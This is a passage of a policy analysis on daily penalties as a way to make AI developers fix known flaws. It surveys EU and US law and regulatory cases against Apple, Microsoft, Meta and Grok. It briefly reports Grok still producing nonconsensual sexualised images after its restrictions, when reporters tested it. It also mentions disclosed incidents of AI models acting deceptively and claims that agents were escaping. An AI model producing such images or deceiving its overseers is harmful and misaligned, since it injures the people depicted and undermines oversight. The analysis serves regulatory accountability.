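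The Commission opened the investigation in December 2023. After the fine, X had 60 working days, until roughly early March 2026, to explain how it would stop misleading users with the checkmarks. It had 90 working days, until roughly late April, to submit a plan for the other two violations. The Commission would set a deadline for carrying out the plan only after a board of national regulators gave an opinion. X therefore could not have owed a daily penalty for failing to carry out the plan until at least two years and four months after the investigation began.

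As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report that the Commission has imposed a periodic penalty payment on X or any other platform under this law. For SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, 5% of daily revenue in early 2026 was about $455,000. Daily penalties at that rate would add up to the €120 million fine in about ten months, or sooner if the Commission counted the revenue of the rest of SpaceX.

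### What the bills in Congress would punish

Congress has passed none of its proposals. In late September, after a White House meeting with AI executives, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The bill with the highest minimum penalty is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful models. Developers would have to join and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They could not release a model, even as open source,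 without complying.

The penalty of at least $1 million a day applies to developers that stay out of the programme or release a model in breach of its rules. A developer that cooperates fully would owe nothing under this provision, even if it failed to fix a dangerous flaw that the tests revealed. The programme might still help indirectly, by giving officials evidence of flaws that they could use under another law. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no change in the bill's status since September 2025, when it was introduced and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. A draft from Senator Blackburn's office includes a similar programme.

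Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the Secure AI Development Act in July 2026. The bill would require companies to give the National Security Agency their models for testing at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company that refused would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the advice resulting from the tests. The Attorney General would first have to give the company notice and seven days to comply, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

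The one-week cure period makes sense because this penalty, too, is for failing to provide access. A week is enough time to hand over a model, though probably not to fix a complicated flaw in one.

It may be hard to tell which models Warner's bill covers. The text published by Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety, or that someone could modify to perform well at them. A developer can calculate whether it used more than 10²⁶ operations, the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, but it cannot easily rule out that someone could modify its model in this way. However, a threshold based on computing power misses small models with dangerous abilities.

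On 24 September, Warner and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set binding standards. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $250,000 per violation per day, so a 90-day violation could cost up to $22.5 million.

Of these three Senate bills, this one could most easily penalize developers for leaving a flaw unrepaired, because the board could write a standard that requires them to fix reported flaws within a certain time. If the board wrote standards only on testing and security, developers would face no penalty for leaving a flaw unrepaired. The board would also have to decide what counts as one violation. If a flaw produced 1,000 harmful answers a day, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 a day if the board counted them as one violation,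 or $250 million a day if it counted each answer separately.

Schatz, Warner and Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, tried to force a vote within days, but a Republican objection blocked it. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would keep trying.

A House discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor to check twice a year whether they followed the safety rules and adequately monitored and reduced risks. According to Roll Call, a developer that broke the audit rules or misled the government would owe up to $1 million a day while the violation continued. However, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the penalty as $1 million per violation. For a 90-day violation, the penalty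 could reach $90 million by Roll Call's account but would be $1 million by the Examiner's.

An auditor could treat an unrepaired flaw as a failure to reduce risk, but probably only if the flaw was extremely dangerous. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Trahan's office that also relies on licensed auditors, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk from a chatbot that occasionally recommends a dangerous dose of medicine might never meet that definition.

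Senators from both parties have also discussed a bill with a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. A duty of care would cover a known flaw more naturally than a duty to share documents would, because ignoring a documented danger is a standard example of carelessness. But the talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

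### State laws already in force or about to start

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million, but the law sets no daily rate.

SB 53 also penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. If a company has promised to fix a certain kind of flaw within 30 days, the attorney general could sue it for taking 90. But companies write their own frameworks, so the law gives them a reason to promise less, or to set no deadline for repairs at all.

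New York enacted the RAISE Act, under which a developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The legislature had originally approved maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lower penalties and a text much closer to California's, without that ban.

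New York's maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. That is only a threefold increase, whereas air regulators fined high priority violators about 13 times as much as regular ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's sales. The increase also requires a new violation, so a developer that left one violation in place might never face the higher maximum.

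Texas is the only one of the three states with a daily penalty. The attorney general must first notify the company and give it 60 days to cure the violation. To cure it, the company must stop the violation, send a written statement with supporting documents, and show that it has changed its internal policies to prevent a recurrence. If the company does not cure the violation, a court can impose $2,000 to $40,000 for each day it continues, in addition to a penalty for the violation itself.

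On paper, the Texas law comes close to a daily penalty for an unrepaired flaw, but it mostly prohibits intentional conduct, such as developing an AI system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate illegally. A company that knows about a flaw and postpones the repair to save money usually does not intend the harm. The law also protects companies that find a violation through their own testing, which gives them less reason to avoid looking for flaws.

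Even when the law applies, the daily penalty is low compared with what a company can gain by leaving a profitable flaw unfixed. The hypothetical company in the first section gained the equivalent of about $78,000 from each day of delay, nearly twice the maximum daily penalty in Texas.

Congress could override all three laws. The Great American AI Act would block state laws on AI development for three years but let states keep regulating how people use AI. That would probably displace most of the California and New York laws and leave much of the Texas one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft act borrows many of its rules from California, New York and a similar Illinois bill. President Trump also signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the federal government can challenge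 the law in court. A bill from Senator Schatz's office would repeal the order.

### The arguments for and against

Sponsors mostly argue that waiting is dangerous and that voluntary promises are too weak. Schatz told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that AI agents were already escaping and doing real harm, and that the companies building them should not regulate themselves. Warner, drawing on his years overseeing the intelligence agencies, argued in a speech quoted in Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) that the worst national security failures often come when the government recognises a threat but does nothing until after a crisis.

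A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders in September to ask for mandatory standards and independent audits. It noted that companies decide how much they voluntarily disclose. It also urged Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further, but both the House draft and the Senate negotiators' draft would override state laws to some degree.

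Critics quoted by the Washington Examiner warn that the House draft's audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets and private records. This concern is strongest for the Hawley–Blumenthal and Warner bills, because a company would have to hand over the model itself, its most valuable product, and a thief could copy it. A penalty for an unrepaired flaw would require much less disclosure, because a regulator can often reproduce a flaw through the public version of a chatbot.

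Developers can also object that, under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's high minimum penalty, a company that sent its files a day late would owe the same $1 million for that day as one that refused to send them at all. The counterargument is that a company with billions in revenue may ignore a smaller penalty, and that a fixed minimum stops officials from bargaining the penalty down, as they did with PSEG Fossil's power plant.

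### One flaw left open for 90 days

Suppose a company earns €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, from a chatbot that runs on its own very large model. A researcher finds that a certain question makes the chatbot recommend a lethal combination of medicines. She reports it to the company, but 90 days later the chatbot still gives the same answer. The table applies the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Article 75c of the AI Act to three versions of this case, assuming that both apply to the company and that the AI Office has the power to order a repair.

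| What the company did during the 90 days | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | EU AI Act, Article 75c |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with regulators, who had not ordered a repair | $0 | €0 |
| Refused to join the testing programme or, in the EU, to supply information under a binding order | At least $90 million | Up to €45 million |
| Cooperated with testing but ignored an order to repair the flaw | $0 | Up to €45 million |

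The EU figures assume that the AI Office set the maximum rate of €500,000 a day and that the penalty started on the first day. The American penalty depends only on whether the company cooperated with testing, so it would be the same if the chatbot had no flaw. The European penalty can depend on the flaw, but only once the AI Office has ordered a repair and the deadline has passed.

If the company gains €67,740 a day by waiting, as in the first section's example, a penalty of €500,000 a day would make the repair worthwhile even at a 14% chance of having to pay. But if the AI Office needed two years to reach its order, as the Commission did with X, the company would already have gained about €49 million. Advocate General Geelhoed objected to relying on a daily penalty alone for this reason. The AI Act partly addresses the problem, because the decision that finds a breach can also include a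 fine for the time already passed. For most breaches the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about €110 million for this company, so the AI Office could take back the whole gain if it chose to.

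## When companies repaired, paid or refused

The AI Act's daily penalties are new, but European competition authorities have used similar ones against large technology companies for twenty years. Clearview could ignore its penalty because it had no obvious assets in Europe to seize. Apple and Microsoft had large European businesses, so they had to expect to pay, yet both let penalties run for weeks or months before complying.

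### Apple and the ten weekly penalties

In August 2021 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) found that Apple had abused its control over the App Store, the only place where iPhone users can get dating apps. Dating-app providers had to take payments through Apple's system and pay a commission of 30%, or 15% for smaller companies. They could not tell users inside the app about other ways to pay. ACM gave Apple two months to change its terms for the Netherlands. If Apple missed the deadline, it would owe €10 million a week, up to €100 million.

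Apple went to court, and in December 2021 a Rotterdam judge suspended the part of the order about the commission and halved the penalty to €5 million a week, with a cap of €50 million. The judge also moved the deadline to 15 January 2022, almost twelve weeks after the date ACM had set.

One day before the deadline, Apple sent ACM a plan and put up an online form where developers could register their interest. *Invordering last onder dwangsom Apple* (2022), ACM's decision to collect the penalties, explains that this did not count as compliance because Apple had not yet changed any terms. On 4 February Apple published terms that let dating apps use another payment system, but only in a separate app for the Netherlands. Developers would have had to pay for a second app and persuade their users to switch to it. They would also have had to choose between a payment system inside the app and a link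 to a website, use a payment company that met Apple's vague criteria, and show users a notice just before they paid. ACM thought the notice would put customers off by implying that the other system was not private and secure. It consulted two outside experts and several dating-app companies to check the terms.

Apple incurred the tenth and last weekly penalty on 26 March and sent ACM a better proposal the next day. On 28 March ACM warned that it might issue a second order with higher penalties if Apple still fell short. Apple published new terms on 30 March. In May ACM judged these insufficient too, according to AppleInsider. Apple made further changes, and in June ACM accepted them and said it no longer needed a second order, according to its *Apple changes unfair conditions, allows alternative payments methods in dating apps*.

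Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said while the penalty was running that Apple "essentially prefers paying periodic fines", according to TechCentral's *Apple accused of preferring fines over obeying antitrust order* (2022). The €50 million cap equalled only about four hours of Apple's European revenue, which Pixel Envy's *Margrethe Vestager Says Tech Giants May Prefer Fines to Compliance* puts at more than $330 million a day.

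However, the penalty was very large compared with what Apple earned from Dutch dating apps. Because the judge had suspended the part about the commission, Apple could still charge 27% on payments outside its system, as Newshub's *Big tech would rather pay fines than comply with rules* (2022) reports. Apple therefore stood to lose about three percentage points of commission. For that loss to match the penalty of €5 million a week, people in the Netherlands would have had to spend about €8.7 billion a year in dating apps, or nearly €500 each.

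Apple must have had another reason to hold out. It may have expected to win its appeal and get the money back, or feared that other countries would demand the same change. ACM's decision gives some support to the second possibility, because Apple defended the separate app as a way to stop developers from using other payment systems outside the Netherlands.

In June 2025 the Rotterdam court upheld almost all of ACM's decision and refused to refund the €50 million, according to ACM. It also revived the part about the commission, with a new penalty of €5 million a week, capped at €50 million. ACM has not enforced this part because Apple is discussing its fees with the European Commission. In March 2026 ACM postponed enforcement until six weeks after the Netherlands' highest administrative court for business cases rules on Apple's appeal. That court does not appear to have ruled yet. Five years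 after the original order, Apple has not had to give up the commission, which is worth far more to it than the terms it changed.

### Microsoft's €1.14 billion

In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had illegally withheld technical information that rivals needed to make their office servers work properly with Windows. These servers manage files, printers and user accounts. The Commission fined Microsoft and gave it 120 days to supply the information on "reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". Microsoft paid this fine in full but did not supply the information as required, according to King & Wood Mallesons, a law firm.

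Microsoft asked a European court to suspend the decision. The Commission held off enforcing it for six months, until the court refused in December 2004. In November 2005 the Commission threatened a penalty of up to €2 million a day from mid-December. In July 2006 it imposed a penalty of €280.5 million for the first 187 days, or €1.5 million a day, because Microsoft's technical documentation was still incomplete. It also raised the maximum to €3 million a day.

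The other dispute was about price. The European Commission's later penalty decision records how Microsoft's offers changed.

| Step by the Commission or the court | Microsoft's next offer |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2006: Commission fixes the first sum and raises the daily maximum | 24 August 2006: cuts many royalties by 30% or more |
| 1 March 2007: Commission formally objects to the prices | 13 April 2007: offers the whole package in Europe for 1% of a licensee's revenue |
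| 17 September 2007: court dismisses almost all of Microsoft's appeal | 22 October 2007: offers the information, without patent rights, for a single payment of €10,000 |

Each offer came five or six weeks after a formal step. The penalty could grow every day in between, so Microsoft seems to have responded more to the formal steps than to the daily penalty. The pattern is only suggestive, because Microsoft also revised its contracts at other times.

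The Commission accepted the October offer. In February 2008 it set the penalty for the high prices at €899 million, covering 488 days. The maximum rates would have brought the penalty to about €1.42 billion, but EU law lets the Commission charge less once a company has complied. The Commission gave Microsoft some credit for the lower prices from May 2007, but none for backdating them to 2004, because the old prices had probably already discouraged customers.

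Delay was valuable to Microsoft. It had 74% of the market for office servers in 2005 and increased its share over the next two years. Until October 2007, no rival had bought a licence to build a directly competing product. Microsoft's 2005 revenue from this market was about €9.6 million a day at the exchange rate in the Commission's decision, so the maximum daily penalty was just under a third of that revenue.

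Microsoft complained that it did not know what price would end the penalty. In March 2007 it asked the Commission for the exact rates, and the Commission answered that setting them was Microsoft's job. Microsoft later argued in court that the Commission could not penalize it without saying precisely how to comply, according to Chillin'Competition's *Case T-167/08 Microsoft v European Commission* (2012). The court disagreed because Microsoft had already accepted pricing principles in 2005 and knew its own technology better than the Commission did.

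The court reduced the €899 million penalty to €860 million in June 2012. Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced* (2012) explains that it did so because the Commission had allowed some of Microsoft's restrictions on open-source products until September 2007. With the earlier €280.5 million, the periodic penalties came to €1.14 billion. In a statement reproduced by MediaLaws, the Commission said that its enforcement had brought innovative products to market, but it was judging its own work.

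### Meta's feed settings in the Netherlands

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on a profile of the user. Facebook and Instagram had one, but it was hard to find, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed when users closed them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this before the general election of 29 October 2025. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) calls the resulting judgment the first of its kind.

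On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court gave Meta two weeks to remember each user's choice and to make the other feed easy to reach from specified pages. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €250,000 a day and a cap of €100 million, according to PYMNTS.

Meta appealed and asked for a pause until 31 January 2026. One day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) paused the order until 31 December, so Dutch voters did not get the new settings in time.

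Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, but said about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March because it was still looking for technical faults. The penalty also applied to partial compliance, so if the delay for the 4% counted as a breach, Meta owed €100,000 a day from 1 January and reached the cap on 19 February. There seems to be no public report that Bits of Freedom has claimed this money.

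By the appeal hearing, Meta had withdrawn its argument that it had obeyed the law all along, saying it would raise it in a full trial instead. On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order and raised the cap from €5 million to €10 million. The court found the lower cap too weak an incentive, given Meta's finances and how quickly the penalty would reach it, but saw too little reason for a cap of €100 million. Sixteen days later, the Amsterdam District Court set the same daily rate and €10 million cap for each company in the Grok case.

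The judges did not consider Bits of Freedom's complaint that Meta had removed useful functions from the feed that does not use profiling, because the group had not formally requested an order about it. Even so, Bits of Freedom (2026) credits the lawsuit with giving most Dutch users a real choice.

### The cases compared

The table adds the earlier cases from pollution control, workplace safety, privacy and AI. Companies rarely publish how much they gain from delay, so most of the figures for it are rough estimates.

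| Case | Daily sum against gain from delay | Cap | Clarity of the repair | Who checked | Did a challenge stop the clock? | Could the authority or claimant collect? | Harsher measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSEG Fossil, US | $10,000, then $27,500 per violation; gain unknown | None | High: named equipment and dates | EPA | Renegotiated before it started | Yes, but settled for $6 million | Court enforcement | Repaired four years late |
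| BP, US | $7,000 per hazard; new repair program cost $500 million | 30 days | Disputed | OSHA | Reached the cap before BP could contest | Yes, $50.6 million | New fines, court order | Paid and agreed to repair |
| Meta ads, Norway | NOK 1 million; 6–13% of estimated local revenue | NOK 82 million | Partial: banned two legal grounds, not the ads | No dispute that the ads continued | No | No, annulled | Europe-wide ban | Did not comply, later changed its legal ground |
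| Clearview, France | €100,000; gain at most about €35,600 | None | Low: faces do not show residence | Nobody | No challenge in France | Apparently not | None within easy reach | Refused |
| Grok, Netherlands | €100,000 per company; gain unknown | €10 million per company | Clear ban, perhaps impossible to meet fully | Offlimits | An appeal would not | Probably | EU investigation, later an EU ban | Unknown |
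| Apple, Netherlands | About €714,000; far above the local gain | €50 million | Clear aim, disputed details | ACM, experts, app companies | Court delayed the start | Yes | Second order with higher penalties | Reached the cap, then repaired |
| Microsoft, EU | Up to €2 million, then €3 million; up to a third of server revenue | None | Low on price | Commission, a trustee, experts, rivals | Only in 2004, before the penalty | Yes, €1.14 billion | Higher daily rate | Repaired after 22 months |
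| Meta feeds, Netherlands | €100,000; gain probably small | €5 million, then €10 million | High: named settings and pages | Any user | Paused for two months | Probably | EU fines or daily penalties | Repaired for about 96% of users within a week of the pause |

### Whether a larger sum brings a repair

Meta's two cases show that the daily sum is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a company will obey. The Dutch penalty was only slightly higher than the Norwegian one, although the Netherlands has more than three times as many people. Yet Meta changed its feeds for most Dutch users within a week of the pause ending, and kept showing the banned ads in Norway for all 82 days. The repair condition predicts this difference, because obeying in Norway meant giving up Meta's most profitable kind of advertising, while the Dutch order only made an existing setting easier to use.

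But the two cases differed in other ways. The Dutch order specified the settings to change, and the court's power to impose a penalty was well established. The Norwegian order left Meta to find another legal ground, and the regulator's power was untested. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the difference in outcome came from the money.

The Apple case is harder to explain by the size of the sum, since the penalty was far larger than anything Apple could have earned from the disputed terms in the Netherlands. The explanation could still hold if Apple also counted the income it might lose from other countries copying the order. That is plausible, but hard to disprove if one can always assume a larger hidden gain.

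Clearview's penalty was also larger than its estimated gain, but the company did not expect to pay it.

### Whether clear duties and outside checks are enough

The Meta and Microsoft cases suggest that penalties work better when the required repair is clear. Anyone could open Instagram and check whether it kept their feed setting, whereas Microsoft and the Commission argued for years about what price was reasonable. However, repairs that are easy to describe are often cheap too. Adding a menu option costs much less than helping rivals enter a profitable market, so these cases don't show whether clarity or low cost made the difference.

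The Apple case is a better test. On 14 February 2022 ACM publicly called the separate-app requirement unnecessary and unreasonable. Apple then knew at least one requirement it had to remove, and it never argued that removing it was technically impossible. It kept the requirement for almost six more weeks and incurred another €30 million in penalties. PSEG Fossil also knew exactly which equipment to install and by when, and still finished four years late.

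Outside checking seems to matter in a more limited way. It only stops a company from passing off a poor repair as a good one, and does not make the company want to do the work. In every case where the company eventually made the repair, someone outside it could see whether the work was done. ACM's experts and the app companies explained why Apple's February terms would not work in practice. Without their explanations, ACM might have accepted a change that almost no developer could use.

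### Whether the threat of something worse explains it

Apple improved its offer one day after it incurred the last penalty. By then it faced no further penalties under the existing order, so the weekly penalties cannot explain the timing. The prospect of a second order explains it better, and so might the Digital Markets Act, which EU lawmakers were then preparing. Apple may also have agreed to the changes earlier in its talks with ACM and finished them that weekend.

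In Apple's case, the harsher measure was itself a larger penalty, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the size of the sum. A ban is different because it can end a whole line of business. The Europe-wide ban may have hurried Meta's switch to asking for consent, while Clearview, which faced no such threat, did nothing. Both cases fit the explanation, but Clearview also expected not to have to pay, so the lack of a threat may have made no difference.

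Microsoft complied five weeks after losing its main appeal, although nobody had threatened to ban its servers. By then it could no longer hope that the court would cancel the order behind the penalty. The ruling made payment much more certain without changing the daily rate or the required repair. Apple is a partial exception, since it changed its terms while still challenging the order.

The cases suggest that companies act when an event such as a court ruling, a ban or the likelihood of a new order changes what they expect to happen next. The steady growth of a penalty seems to matter less. If so, a daily penalty needs regular dates on which the authority collects what the company owes and raises the rate. The evidence for this is limited because it comes mainly from the dates in two cases, Apple's and Microsoft's.

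### What well-known disputes leave out

These eight cases are weak evidence of how often daily penalties work, because newspapers rarely report on a company that makes the repair during the cure period. If authorities threaten 100 companies with a daily penalty and 90 make the repair in time, someone who studies only the ten that fight will conclude that the threat usually fails.

OSHA's failure-to-abate penalties, for example, may be rare partly because most employers fix the hazard in time. The studies of paper mills and air polluters avoid much of the bias because they also include plants that obeyed.

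The sample also favours disputes over large profits. Most of the companies could afford years of litigation, and several orders threatened an important part of their business. A company asked to fix an ordinary software fault may have much less reason to resist. Two of the eight cases involve Meta and three come from the Netherlands, so the sample partly reflects one company's habits and one country's legal system.

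Some of the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because the public may never hear about cases where a company ignored an order and the regulator quietly gave up. A fairer test would examine every daily-penalty order that one regulator issued over several years, including those that companies obeyed before the penalty began.

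## Designing a daily penalty for a known flaw in an AI system

Apple and Microsoft seem to have changed course when a ruling or the threat of a second order changed what they expected to happen next. An authority can schedule similar decisions as part of a daily penalty for a persistent flaw in an AI system, but it will find it much harder to establish whether the developer has repaired the flaw.

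Suppose a company earns €1 billion a year from a chatbot with a popular feature that answers questions about medicines. A pharmacist notices that the chatbot often tells people who take warfarin, a blood thinner, that they can safely take ibuprofen for a headache. The combination can cause serious bleeding. She tells the company, which thanks her but doesn't fix the problem.

### Why a repair is hard to see

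A factory inspector can see whether a punch press has a guard, but it is harder to check whether a chatbot's flaw has been fixed. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may give a safe answer nine times and a dangerous one the tenth, and even twenty safe answers in a row are weak evidence of a fix.

A developer can also fix only the examples in a report and leave other cases of the same flaw. The chatbot might answer the pharmacist's questions correctly but still fail when someone uses a brand name for ibuprofen or mentions the warfarin three messages earlier.

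Something similar happened with Grok after X announced its restrictions on 14 January 2026. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other in clothes and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. According to the fuller account in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 about two weeks later, a difference that could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

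xAI had largely stopped the Grok account on X from posting such images, but the Grok chatbot still made them. The reporters had also found a workable way to test for consent. They told Grok that the subjects had not agreed, when in fact they had.

Developers can make large repairs to a model after launch. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the model OpenAI launched in August 2025 with a later version. The later version scored 0.926 on OpenAI's test of conversations about mental health, up from 0.273, and 0.976 on its test for emotional reliance on the chatbot, up from 0.507. However, OpenAI repaired the model and wrote the tests, so an outsider cannot tell how well the repair works in other conversations.

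A developer that has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall every copy, because anyone may have kept one. A penalty that ran until the last flawed copy disappeared would therefore never end. The order should require only what the developer can still do, which is to fix its own service and the version on its download page, and to warn the businesses it knows are using the model. Old copies would still have the flaw, so for a really dangerous one the authority would have to act before the release.

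### What counts as a flaw, and who may report it

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for reporting AI flaws that draws on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others. It defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition is too broad for a penalty, because a company cannot know in advance which implicit policies it has to obey. It suits a reporting form, because recipients can discard weak reports.

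A flaw can be penalized only if it breaches a duty in a law or an order and someone other than the reporter has reproduced it in a version that people still use. The authority should describe the flaw by the harm it can cause rather than the wording of a particular exchange. In the invented case, it might write that the chatbot tells people on blood thinners that a painkiller is safe when it raises their risk of bleeding. This description covers brand names and rephrased questions but not every mistake about medicine. Companies will argue about what the description covers, and the authority will sometimes make it too broad or too narrow.

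If an independent laboratory has to reproduce each flaw, there is little reason to restrict who may report one, whether users, researchers, competitors or the company's own staff. Staff may need anonymity, but Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 reporting channels they surveyed allowed it. The channels' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Reporters wanted short forms but recipients wanted detail, so the FLARE-AI form requires six fields and offers up to 30.

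Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reporting the flaw accessed it and where that person was, but most forms have a field only for the model's name. The Grok tests show why the means of access matters. A penalty case would also need a record of how many times the person tried and how often the chatbot failed.

Several chatbots may share a flaw, and FLARE-AI can send one report to many developers at once. Each developer would then need its own notice and deadline. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that route reports this way, along with legal protection for testers who follow good-faith rules. Without that protection, a company could threaten to sue the person whose report might cost it millions. A drawback of the protection is that some attackers will claim to be testers.

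FLARE-AI was not built to support penalties. It keeps no copy of a report by default and does not format reports for regulators, so an authority would need its own register to prove when a company learned of a flaw. It also does not accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime.

### When the clock starts

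The daily penalty could reasonably start on the day the authority tells the company that a laboratory has reproduced the flaw. If it started with the pharmacist's first message, anyone could put a company at risk of a penalty with a mistaken complaint. Waiting for a court ruling would let the company delay for years without penalty. The laboratory might get ten days to reproduce the flaw. Once the company has been notified, the law could presume that the flaw persists until the company passes a test, much as the Clean Air Act presumes that a violation continues, so the authority would not have to prove the flaw again each day.

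A cure period of thirty days after the notice seems reasonable for the warfarin flaw, between the seven days in Warner's bill and the sixty in the Texas law. Developers can often add a filter in days but may need weeks to retrain a model and check that nothing else has broken, so the authority should be able to set a longer period if the developer shows why it needs one.

The most serious objection to a daily penalty is that companies may stop looking for flaws, because a company that finds one creates the evidence against itself. Developers now do a good deal of this searching voluntarily. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) explains how OpenAI searches real conversations for failures that its laboratory tests missed. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of models acting deceptively, along with a framework for reporting such behaviour,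 according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026).

That openness is already fragile. OpenAI promised the disclosure framework after confirming its role in an incident involving a German wiki filled by AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. A penalty could easily lead companies to stay silent for longer.

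The best response is to give credit for self-reporting, for instance a cure period of 60 days instead of 30. At a penalty of €70,000 a day, the extra month could save the company €2.1 million, so it would gain by finding the flaw before an outsider does. But users would face the flaw for up to 30 more days. The credit also gives a company no reason to report flaws it expects no outsider to find, since it would pay no penalty for staying silent about them. An authority could start the penalty on the day the company's own documents show that it knew about the flaw, but then some companies would write less down.

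### Switching the feature off in the meantime

A company can often make a system safer long before it can fix the flaw, by adding a warning, substituting a fixed answer, going back to an earlier version or switching the feature off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its tests had missed, then used those failures to write new tests. Only a limited group inside OpenAI was using the model, so the pause probably cost much less than switching off a public product.

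For the warfarin flaw, the authority could require a prominent warning within three days, because a warning takes little work to add and immediately reduces the danger. Some people will ignore the warning, so it should not stop the daily penalty. Switching off the feature should pause the penalty for as long as users cannot reach the flaw by any route.

This gives the company a reason to finish the repair without any penalty. Suppose the medicines feature makes a profit of €50,000 a day. A careful version would make only €20,000 a day, because it would send many people to a pharmacist, and €4,000 of that would go to staff who review answers. The repair would reduce profit by €34,000 a day if the flawed version were still on, but would add €16,000 a day once the feature was off.

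If the repaired version would lose money, however, the company will leave the feature off, and people who relied on it for good answers will no longer get them. An authority should therefore be slower to force a shutdown here than with Grok's image editing.

### Setting the daily rate

Assume that the repair costs €2 million and that the company can earn 10% a year on money it has not yet spent. Its gain from delay is:

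| Source of the gain | Per day |
|---|---|
| Return on the postponed €2 million | €548 |
| Reviewers it does not have to employ | €4,000 |
| Profit that the repair would remove | €30,000 |
| Total | €34,548 |

If the company believes there is a 50% chance it will have to pay, the penalty must exceed €69,096 a day to meet the repair condition, so the authority sets it at €70,000.

Most of that figure comes from profit, which only the company knows. The authority could order the company to disclose the feature's usage and revenue, and charge the legal maximum if it refuses. Under a ceiling of 5% of average daily revenue, as in the EU laws, the maximum here would be about €137,000, nearly twice what the company would pay if it disclosed the data.

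A penalty of €70,000 a day would ruin a developer with revenue of €2 million a year, or about €5,500 a day. Scaling the rate to revenue solves this, but can make the penalty too small to work. Five per cent of that developer's daily revenue is €274, so if the flawed feature earns it €600 a day, it makes more money by delaying the fix, even if it is certain to be penalised. For very small companies and volunteers with no revenue, an order to switch the feature off makes more sense than a daily penalty. Such an order is harsh on a company with only one product, but it can end the harm without bankrupting the company through penalties.

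### Raising the rate and limiting the total

The evidence from Apple and Microsoft is thin, but it suggests that the penalty should rise on fixed dates. Every 30 days the authority could collect what the company owes and double the rate, up to the ceiling of €137,000. It should not double the rate after each failed repair, because a company would then put off asking for a test until it was almost certain to pass.

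A cap on the total penalty again lets a company profit by paying it and leaving the fault in place. Keeping the flawed feature forever is worth about €126 million to this company, including the repair cost it avoids, so it would pay a €10 million cap rather than fix the fault. But courts dislike penalties that can grow without limit, and a company should be able to work out the most it could owe.

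A time limit could cap the total penalty without ever making delay free. If the company has not passed the test 180 days after the penalty begins, the authority orders it to switch the feature off. By then the company would owe about €22.6 million. If there is a 50% chance that it has to pay, its expected cost is €11.3 million, compared with the €6.2 million it would gain by waiting.

Threatening to withdraw a whole model works only if the company believes the regulator would do it, and a regulator may hesitate when thousands of businesses use the model. Switching off one feature harms far fewer people, so that threat is more credible, but the developer has to be able to separate the flaw from the rest of the product.

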